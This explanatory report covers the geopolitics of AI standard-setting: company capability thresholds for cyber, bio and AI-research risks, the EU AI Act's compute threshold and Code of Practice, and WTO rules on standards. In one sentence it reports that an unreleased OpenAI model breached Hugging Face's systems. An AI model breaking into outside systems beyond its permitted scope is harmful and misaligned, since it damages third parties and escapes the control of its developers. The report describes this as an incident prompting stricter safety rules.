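# The Geopolitics of AI Standard-Setting: Who Defines Dangerous Capabilities, Writes the Standards and Can Afford to Comply

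## What are capability thresholds and technical standards, and why do states compete over them?

AI standard-setting means deciding which abilities of an AI model count as dangerous, how to measure them, and what a developer must do once a model has them. Companies, legislatures, security agencies and technical committees take part. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, for example in carrying out cyberattacks, at which extra safeguards or duties begin. A technical standard is an agreed document on how to build, test or manage something. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

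Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at the time. Few countries have firms that build them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed eight notable examples as of March 2025, five from American companies and three from Chinese ones. The European Union had none on the list, although it had already passed a general law on AI. A government in that position can influence the technology more through its rules than through its industry.

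### From a dangerous ability to a legal duty

Finding flaws in software is an example of a potentially dangerous capability. Every large program contains mistakes that its programmers missed, and some let an outsider read private data or take control of a machine. A model that finds these mistakes quickly is useful both to a company that wants to repair its product and to a criminal who wants to break into it. Turning that fact into a legal duty for the model's developer takes five decisions, and different people can make each one.

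The first is to name the ability as dangerous. A developer can do this in its safety framework, a published policy listing the capabilities it worries about and how it plans to handle them. A parliament can do it in a statute, and an intelligence agency can do it in secret. Naming involves a judgement about people as well as about the model. *Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Calling flaw-finding dangerous therefore means estimating how many people would misuse it and how much damage they would do, which experiments on the model alone cannot settle. The Act also defines "high-impact capabilities" without naming particular abilities. The term covers capabilities that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown, so what qualifies changes as the technology advances.

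Next, someone has to set a level, somewhere between a model that spots a textbook error in a student's program and one that breaks into a well-defended network unaided. Because ability is hard to measure, rule-makers often use a compute threshold instead, which is an amount of training computation above which they presume that a model needs extra scrutiny. The EU has one. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Engineers commonly estimate the total for a language model by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

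Training computation is an attractive basis for a threshold because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it measures what went into a model, and better data or a newer training method can make one model far more capable than another trained with the same amount. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and they mention the number of users as another possible measure. They also want policymakers to be able to replace a measure that stops working, as well as change the cutoff. The preamble of the AI Act similarly calls for thresholds to be strong predictors of capability and risk. If methods improve and nobody revises the threshold, small but dangerous models will fall below it, so the power to revise a threshold matters nearly as much as the power to set it.

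A capability threshold means little without a test of whether a model has reached it. Evaluators might give the model a hundred programs with known flaws and count how many flaws it finds. They must decide how long it may work, whether it can run the code, how many attempts it gets and whether to switch off its trained refusals. Each choice affects the score, so two honest laboratories could disagree about whether the same model meets the threshold. The test's designer may be the developer, a government institute, a hired evaluator or a university group. In the United States, the federal benchmark for cyber capability is classified. Bommasani and colleagues point to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, which leaves test designers considerable discretion.

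A committee can then turn one laboratory's method into a standard that specifies how many runs to make, what to record and who is competent to do the work. Standards bodies are the organisations whose committees draft and approve these documents. The best known internationally are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and their European counterparts are CEN and CENELEC. The drafters may be engineers from the companies under scrutiny, academics, civil servants or consumer groups, depending on who attends and whom the rules admit.

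Finally, lawmakers and regulators decide what consequences the result has. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold might have to report to an authority, restrict access, guard the model against theft or pay for an audit. Its compliance cost is the total cost of these duties, including staff time and delays.

The EU explicitly ties the committee's document to the law. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requests and then lists in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Under *Article 40* of the European Union's AI Act, a system or model that conforms to such a standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities presume it meets the legal duties the standard covers. The provision also applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. In its 2024 *Harmonised Standards for the European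 AI Act*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) explained that CEN and CENELEC were leading the drafting at the Commission's request.

A company may ignore a harmonised standard, but it must then use its own evidence to show that it complies with the law, which will often be slower and less certain. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) concludes that standards governments build into their rules are formally voluntary but binding in practice. A committee that decides how many hours a cyber test must last may therefore determine much of what it costs to comply with a statute, without legislators voting on the number.

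### Committee standards and market standards

Many standards never pass through a committee. In a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Junhua Zhu distinguishes *de jure* standards, which bodies with recognised authority set through formal procedures, from *de facto* standards, which companies develop and which prevail because those companies dominate a market. Adobe's PDF, for example, began as a *de facto* standard and was already widely used in offices when ISO adopted it as an international standard in 2008.

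Governments can encourage the market route. China's "national AI team" consists of 23 private companies that the state selected and supplied with scarce resources. Tencent, for example, received public medical data, and Baidu received space for testing autonomous vehicles. The companies run open platforms that give smaller firms data, software tools and computing power. Zhu argues that the smaller firms come to depend on these tools, so the industry adopts the leader's technical choices. The argument is plausible, though Zhu gives no figures for how many firms have found it hard to leave the platforms.

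A test for dangerous abilities could spread in the same way. If one developer's flaw-finding test is free and convenient, rivals may start reporting their results on it, and a regulator in a hurry may copy it into a rule. A company can change its own test overnight, while standards committees are slower but give outsiders a chance to object. Standards bodies that accept the code of practice in the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* must normally allow at least 60 days for comments on a draft.

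### What a state gains from writing the standard

Common standards save everyone money because products work together and firms do not have to repeat the same tests for each customer. States compete over whose standard becomes the common one. The European Union's AI Act sets harmonised rules for placing AI systems on the EU market, so a developer in California or Hangzhou that wants European customers has to meet them. If those rules follow a procedure that some firms already use, those firms are ready when the rules take effect, while their competitors must retrain staff, rebuild their testing software, repeat tests on models already on sale and perhaps delay a release. A firm may also find it cheaper to follow one strict rule everywhere than to keep several versions of its product. This spreads EU rules abroad, which scholars call the Brussels effect.

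In a 2018 white paper, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which sits under the industry ministry, treated the infancy of international AI standards as a chance for China to lead if it acted fast. Zhu reads this as an ambition to set norms after decades of adopting them from Western countries. White papers and national strategies are good evidence that governments want to write the standards, but weaker evidence that they benefit from doing so.

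Security gives states a second motive. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, lists national security and digital sovereignty among the aims that China, the United States, the EU and several smaller powers all pursue, each with its own priorities. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input. A government has a direct security interest in flaw-finding, because it wants to know before its adversaries do which models could break into its power grid, and its own agencies may want to use those models. It also has reason to keep a good test secret, since details of the flaws that a model can find would help attackers. But a secret test is hard to turn into a standard, because others can follow a standard only if they can read it.

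Political values also shape standards. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote a standard for generative AI that lists the main security risks in training data and output. According to Zhu, violations of "core socialist values" come first, ahead of discrimination and breaches of commercial law. The preamble of the AI Act, as published by the Council of the European Union, calls for AI and its rules to develop in accordance with Union values and fundamental rights. An evaluator using the Chinese list will mark down answers that a European evaluator would not look for. This matters much more for tests of what a model writes than for tests of whether it can exploit software flaws, which are the same in China and Europe.

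### How trade law gives international standards weight

The WTO agreement gives international standards a legal standing that company tests and purely national standards lack. Under Article 2.4, when one of the WTO's members (166 in 2024) needs a technical regulation, meaning mandatory requirements for a product, it must base the regulation on relevant international standards if they exist or are nearly complete. It may depart from them where they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation accords with international standards and pursues an aim named in the agreement, such as health, safety or national security, other members must presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade, unless they can show otherwise.

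The WTO presumption resembles the one in the EU's AI Act, but it protects a government from other governments rather than a company from its regulator.

If ISO and IEC agreed on a procedure for measuring flaw-finding and a country made it compulsory for AI products, a trading partner that objected would start at a disadvantage. If the country instead wrote a different test that could significantly harm trade, it would have to notify other WTO members of the draft, take their comments into account and, on request, identify where the draft departed from the international text. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO in 2021. National standards bodies that accept the agreement's code of practice must also base their voluntary standards on international ones where they can. A delegation that wins an argument in an ISO committee therefore gains influence over rules in countries it has never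 lobbied.

Only some committees can confer this standing, because the agreement defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. CEN and CENELEC do not qualify because they are regional, and a private arrangement between the United States and China would not qualify either.

It is unsettled how much of this applies to AI, and Da Fonseca Azevedo lists whether AI fits the agreement at all among the open problems. The agreement covers goods but not services. A model inside a car or a medical device is part of a product, but the same model behind a website looks more like a computer service, which falls under a different WTO treaty. The agreement also excludes specifications that governments write for their own purchases, so a state that imposes its tests through procurement contracts avoids these duties. A government that cites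 national security can also argue that an international test is inadequate for its purpose. The duty to follow international standards is therefore likely to be weakest for the capabilities that worry governments most.

The European Union passes a general law, then asks standards committees to fill in much of the technical detail. In the United States, according to CERRE, federal policy has moved from a market-driven approach towards steering the whole industry, with the race with China as the justification, while California and New York have passed their own AI laws. In China, the state sets the aims and publishes the national standards, and companies and research institutes draft them, a pattern Zhu calls "enterprise-led and state-guided".

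## How do AI companies define a dangerous capability?

OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023. At a summit in Seoul the following year, the leading AI companies adopted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each developer agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately reduced them. The companies chose the thresholds, the tests and the safeguards themselves.

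A framework is essentially a set of if-then promises. If tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. Some safeguards protect the model against theft, while others limit what users can get from it, for example by filtering requests or checking customers' identities. Most frameworks cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research.

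OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI may not release it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model, because a model can do damage before customers use it. In July 2026, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

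Not every framework has all these parts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a December 2025 comparison in which METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined twelve safety policies. Nine policies contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and nine specified how often to run tests. Eight gave conditions for halting development, and all twelve had some mechanism for accountability. These counts don't measure how strict each part is.

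### Three companies' thresholds

Anterola and colleagues also compared the wording of three policies, from Anthropic (the developer of Claude), Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

| Policy | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.2 (April 2026) | No threshold | Lower: significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Upper: significant help to expert-backed teams, with potential damage far beyond COVID-19 | AI progress at double the expected rate, plausibly because of automation |
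| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Enough help to actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm at severe scale | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: does so against many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises new attack strategies from a general goal | High: meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering cycle unaided | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

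OpenAI's cyber thresholds are based on what a model can do. Testers can have the model attack a simulated network and see whether it breaks in, without predicting how criminals will behave. Google DeepMind's threshold is based on added harm compared with a world without generative AI, so applying it also requires estimating misuse. The same model could reach OpenAI's High level but fall short of Google DeepMind's threshold, for instance because few attackers could get access to it.

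Anthropic has no threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities. Version 2.2 of its policy listed sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible danger but left the threshold and the safeguards undecided. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for cyber capabilities, but its policy does not oblige it to respond to any particular result.

Two models released in April 2026 show the practical difference. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and set up a trusted-access programme. Mythos Preview did better on the test but triggered no requirements in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic could still take precautions, but its policy did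 not oblige it to.

The biological thresholds are more similar. All three companies' lower thresholds cover help to people with limited skills or resources. Anthropic's and OpenAI's upper thresholds cover help to experts, while Google DeepMind has no equivalent.

AI research is on the list because models that greatly speed up the development of better models could bring on every other danger before defences are ready. Anterola and colleagues show that the Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds can be equivalent. If a normal year's progress is one unit, Anthropic's threshold of double the normal rate for a year produces two units, one more than normal. OpenAI's threshold is five times the normal rate for "several months". If that means three months, it produces 1.25 units instead of 0.25, which is also one more than normal.

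They therefore propose a common threshold of five times the normal rate of progress for at least three months, and they tried it on Mythos Preview. They measured progress with Anthropic's calculation of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, well below the proposed threshold. Anthropic's own threshold is only a doubling, but the company measures progress over a year and also considers whether automation plausibly caused the acceleration.

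### Measuring expected harm

Anterola and colleagues put cyber thresholds on one scale by calculating the expected harm from each type of attack. They multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. They do this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that the model adds.

In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to extort money from mid-sized companies. 2% succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage, so the expected harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $100 million a year. Then a new model makes it easier to find software flaws. Attempts rise to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, while the damage per success stays the same. The expected harm is now 1,500 × 0.04 × $5 million, or $300 million a year, so the model adds $200 million. The extra attempts alone would have added $50 million, and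 the higher success rate alone $100 million. The other $50 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed at the higher rate.

That result is for a model that anyone can use through a public API, an online service for using a model that runs on the developer's computers. Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 2 for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters, retrain it and remove its safety features. In the example, the added harm becomes $400 million and the total $500 million. If the developer admits only vetted customers, the factor for mid-level criminal groups is 0.009, and the same model adds $1.8 million in harm.

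A rule that allowed at most $250 million of added harm would therefore permit this model behind a public API but forbid it as a download, even though its abilities are the same in both cases. But Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the factor of 2 is a guess. With a factor of 1.2, the download would add $240 million and also be legal. Regulating open-weight models on this basis would require measurements that do not yet exist.

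Their estimates for real cybercrime are just as fragile. They start from worldwide damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their assumptions, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $68 billion a year if offered through a public API, $136 billion if released as open weights and $0.3 billion if limited to vetted customers. They compare these totals with the $1 billion in damage that California and New York use in defining catastrophic risk, but California's figure applies to a single incident, while their totals cover a year of mostly small crimes.

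Nearly three quarters of the $68 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud. On the same assumptions, even a model that never completed the simulated network attack would add about $50 billion, so the calculation barely distinguishes the models that worry governments from weaker ones. It also leaves out the benefit to defenders. In another respect the estimate is too low, because the published tables count only the additional attacks, while the formula also includes the higher success of attackers who were already active. In the invented example, counting only the additional attacks would halve the added harm to $100 million.

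Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber threshold on whether a model can complete the 32-step attack, not on these dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the attack using no more than 100 million tokens, which no model had done before 2026. Models get further when they can use more computation, so without a fixed token budget, a developer could keep a model below the threshold by testing it with less computation.

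To prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success in any number of runs meets that condition. A regulator who wanted to guard against luck would have to set a higher threshold.

### Why biology has no numerical threshold

The same method produced no threshold for biological weapons. Researchers can check an estimate of cybercrime against police reports, breach records and simulated networks. Experts can also estimate how often people attempt sophisticated biological attacks, how often the attacks succeed and how many people they kill, but such attacks are so rare that there is no record of past ones to check the estimates against.

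The available tests are also incomplete, because they mostly measure knowledge and reveal much less about the practical stages of an attack. An attacker would have to plan, obtain materials, work with them in a laboratory and deliver the result. The chances of success at each stage multiply, so if a group has a 1% chance of getting through the laboratory work, even perfect planning advice cannot raise its overall chance above 1%. Models already score near the maximum on some of the knowledge tests. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covered every stage, had been independently validated and still left room for better models to score higher.

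Experiments with people have not settled the question. In 2024 RAND, a research institute, compared attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model and found no statistically significant difference in their viability. In later trials by Anthropic, access to Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.82, and access to Opus 4.5 raised them by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The next model, Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the differences between models may be noise. Laboratory automation could also lower the practical barriers, so past results are a poor guide to later models.

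Companies have responded with precautionary decisions. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower threshold. Such caution is defensible when the possible harm is so large, but it means the company's judgement, rather than a measurement, determines whether a model is treated as dangerous.

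### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee has oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes this more loosely, with determinations that "may be" reviewed with the group and overseen by the committee.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and planned tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations.

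After further evaluations, OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026). A model rated Critical can be released if OpenAI considers its safeguards sufficient. Astra's safeguards included limits on access to its most powerful cyber tools. OpenAI warned that the safeguards could also block legitimate work by mistake, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

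Outside testers can find mistakes in such a decision, but the framework leaves it with the company. The company does not always choose the easy answer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays" to research from the security work that followed the Hugging Face breach and the first Astra findings. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models intended for release. Its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. In November OpenAI also reported holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These measures were a real burden, although a Critical rating is also publicity for a powerful model.

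Anthropic's handling of its upper biological threshold is less reassuring. In its April 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that, at face value, the threshold's wording already covered many models, because they gave "significant help" to people working on biological weapons. It considered that reading too literal, judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold and expected to revise the wording. Anthropic may well be right about the danger, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can reinterpret it after seeing the test results.

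OpenAI is changing its rules too. In August 2026 it announced a revision of its Preparedness Framework. At the time, it was applying the April 2025 version to Astra. By late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was also working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

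### The case for and against company-written thresholds

Developers know their models better than anyone and can act quickly. They can test a model during training and inspect its internal activity, which outsiders can do only with their permission. OpenAI published its first Astra finding within a day of reaching it, whereas a legislature might need months to agree on a definition. Frameworks also have to cover abilities that no model has yet shown, so their rules need to be easy to revise.

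The same flexibility makes the promises weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

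A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the low scores don't only reflect the difficulty of holding a young industry to the standards of nuclear power. However, the scores measure written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its document. The assessment also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the clearer structure of OpenAI's 2025 version but objected that the sections on safeguards don't specify how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

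Competition can loosen the promises further. When OpenAI issued that version, it said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). Google DeepMind warns in its framework that its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Anthropic calls safety a collective action problem, one that no developer can solve alone.

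A clause about rivals has some logic. Suppose that in the invented example a competitor's model has already raised expected harm from $100 million to $300 million. A second model of equal ability may add very little harm, because criminals already have the first. Strict safeguards would then lose its developer customers and prevent few attacks. But every developer can reason this way after every release, so protection can fall step by step even though no company, by its own calculation, has added much harm. Stelling and colleagues warn of the same problem when companies measure risk relative to competitors.

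Whether a capability counts as dangerous depends heavily on the baseline a company uses. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares a model with a world that has no generative AI, and OpenAI's High threshold in biology compares it with the tools available in 2021. Both baselines stay fixed when a rival releases something new. A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards in response to rivals has the same effect as a baseline that shifts with their releases, even if the threshold stays fixed.

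Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum that companies may exceed, but they note that no existing authority could enforce it across companies. Lawmakers have instead begun to build on the companies' own documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, based on its Preparedness Framework, to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. California can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks but not for missing a shared threshold, so developers have a reason to keep their promises vague.

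## How does the European Union decide which models pose systemic risk?

The European Union starts from how much computation a developer used to train a model, whereas company frameworks start from what the model can do. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can add models trained with less computation. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers and has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

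### How a model enters the category

The computing threshold for general-purpose models is lower. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents.

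The European Commission's consolidated *Article 51* classifies a model as posing systemic risk if evaluations show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, without requiring an evaluation first, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold was unchanged in the text of 27 July 2026, which includes the year's amendments to the Act.

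A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that its model will cross it, according to the Commission's summary of *Article 52*. Developers usually know early because, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out from the Act's preamble, companies allocate computing resources before training begins. A company that commits its chips in January to a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore struggle to claim, when the run ends in June, that it had not expected to cross the threshold.

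The developer may send arguments against the classification with its notification. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, those arguments must concern the model's capabilities. For example, a company might show that a training run went badly and that the resulting model scores far below the leading ones. Promising to be careful with a powerful model would not be enough. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Act treats a successful challenge as an exception.

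The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, it can also designate a model with systemic risk whose developer failed to notify it. Because the test covers impact as well as capabilities, a very widely used model could qualify without being the most capable. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation, but only with new evidence.

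The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which alters details of a law without a new legislative process. Article 51 requires it to do this when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

### A third of the line

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a third of the EU's threshold, although V3 was near the frontier at the time.

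Only V3's active parameters count towards the total. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold of 10²⁵, but would include calculations that the computers never performed. With the same design, DeepSeek could have trained V3 on about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it did, before reaching the threshold.

In the same month, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained that the compute threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then developing. The presumption would not have covered V3, so to bring it into the category, someone would have had to show that its capabilities were high enough or persuade the Commission to designate it. Both routes require the kind of evidence that a compute threshold is supposed to make unnecessary.

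### Is computation a good measure?

The main argument for the threshold is that the figure is available before there is a model to test. The figure also does not depend on how evaluators run their tests, so two companies that disagree about what makes a cyberattack dangerous can still calculate it by multiplying the same three numbers. This gives a regulator with a small staff an easy way to decide which developers deserve attention.

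The numbers are harder to check from outside. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results (summarised in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A developer just below the threshold has an obvious reason to keep its estimate low, and a regulator cannot work out the total computation by using the finished model.

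Improving efficiency is a deeper problem. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, a model trained in 2026 would need only 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match one that needed 10²⁵ in 2024, and it would escape the presumption. The halving rate is hypothetical, but V3 shows that a capable model can already fall well below the threshold.

Larger training budgets cause the opposite error, in which the threshold covers models that are no longer among the most advanced. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but the threshold is a fixed number. If the leading model took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have used 2% as much compute, yet the Act would still presume that it had high-impact capabilities. More such models will exceed the threshold as computing gets cheaper. Their developers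 can contest the classification, but the Commission would then spend time reviewing models that raise little concern.

The Commission cannot fix both problems by moving the threshold. Lowering it would catch more of the efficient models but also bring in more mediocre ones, and raising it would do the reverse. A good result therefore depends on the Commission designating dangerous models below the threshold and accepting well-founded challenges from providers of harmless models above it.

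After the main training run, developers now improve models through reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts at problems. Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, so this later training counts too. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes another six. At that rate, a model like V3 could still generate and learn from about 23 trillion tokens before reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than it was originally trained on.

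The threshold doesn't count the computation customers use to run a model after release, although this also improves results. A model below the threshold that uses a lot of computation on each task may outperform one above it that has to answer quickly. The developer can't count this computation in advance because it depends on how much each customer is willing to pay.

The compute threshold is therefore more useful for choosing which developers to question than for judging which models are dangerous. No other first filter is as easy to apply. But if the Commission rarely designated models below the threshold, compute would in practice define systemic risk, and developers of efficient models would avoid the safety duties regardless of what their models could do.

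### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out the safety duties in general terms. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives developers the details. According to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 13 independent experts drew up the code. Others, including law firm partner Wayne Cleghorn, took part through working groups.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a code with three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every developer of general-purpose models, while the one on safety and security is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, have confirmed that developers can use the code to demonstrate compliance.

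This gives weaker protection than a harmonised standard would. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity, and the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write one for general-purpose models. For now, a text by 13 experts covers much of what the Act's drafters had assigned to standards committees.

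The Commission expects developers of the most advanced models to address several kinds of large-scale harm:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents
- loss of control over a model
- offensive cyber operations
- harmful manipulation
- threats to fundamental rights

The list covers more risks than the companies' own frameworks have in common. It can also bind a company where its own policy does not. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, for example, but the company must still answer to the Commission for the cyber risks of its models with systemic risk.

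Each signatory to the code sets its own risk tiers and explains which levels of risk it will accept. The companies' definitions can therefore continue to differ under European supervision. The code does not fix how capable a model must be before it needs a given safeguard, so the AI Office has no common threshold for judging the tiers and has to argue with each company about whether they are reasonable.

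The code is more specific about internal organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, under which a developer must allocate responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company can meet much of this requirement with an organisation chart and a budget, but the requirement makes it harder to claim later that nobody was responsible for a decision.

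### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. In September 2026, the Commission's list showed 21 companies, including Anthropic, that had signed the whole code.

Meta refused to sign the code, claiming that it restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" on AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest as "overreach", according to TechInformed. Both companies must still comply with the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a developer that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. Meta has to do so for all its duties, and xAI for those on transparency and copyright.

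No Chinese company was among the first signatories, and no major Chinese developer was on the list in September 2026. The Act still applies to them if they offer models in the EU. But a developer whose models stay below 10²⁵ FLOP would gain little from signing the safety chapter, because the duties it covers would not apply unless the Commission classified one of its models on other grounds. The Act also has an exemption for some open-source models. The missing signatures alone are therefore poor evidence that Chinese companies reject the safety rules.

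### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can start by requesting documents and other information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*.

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk where an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate.

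Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so a developer with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of it.

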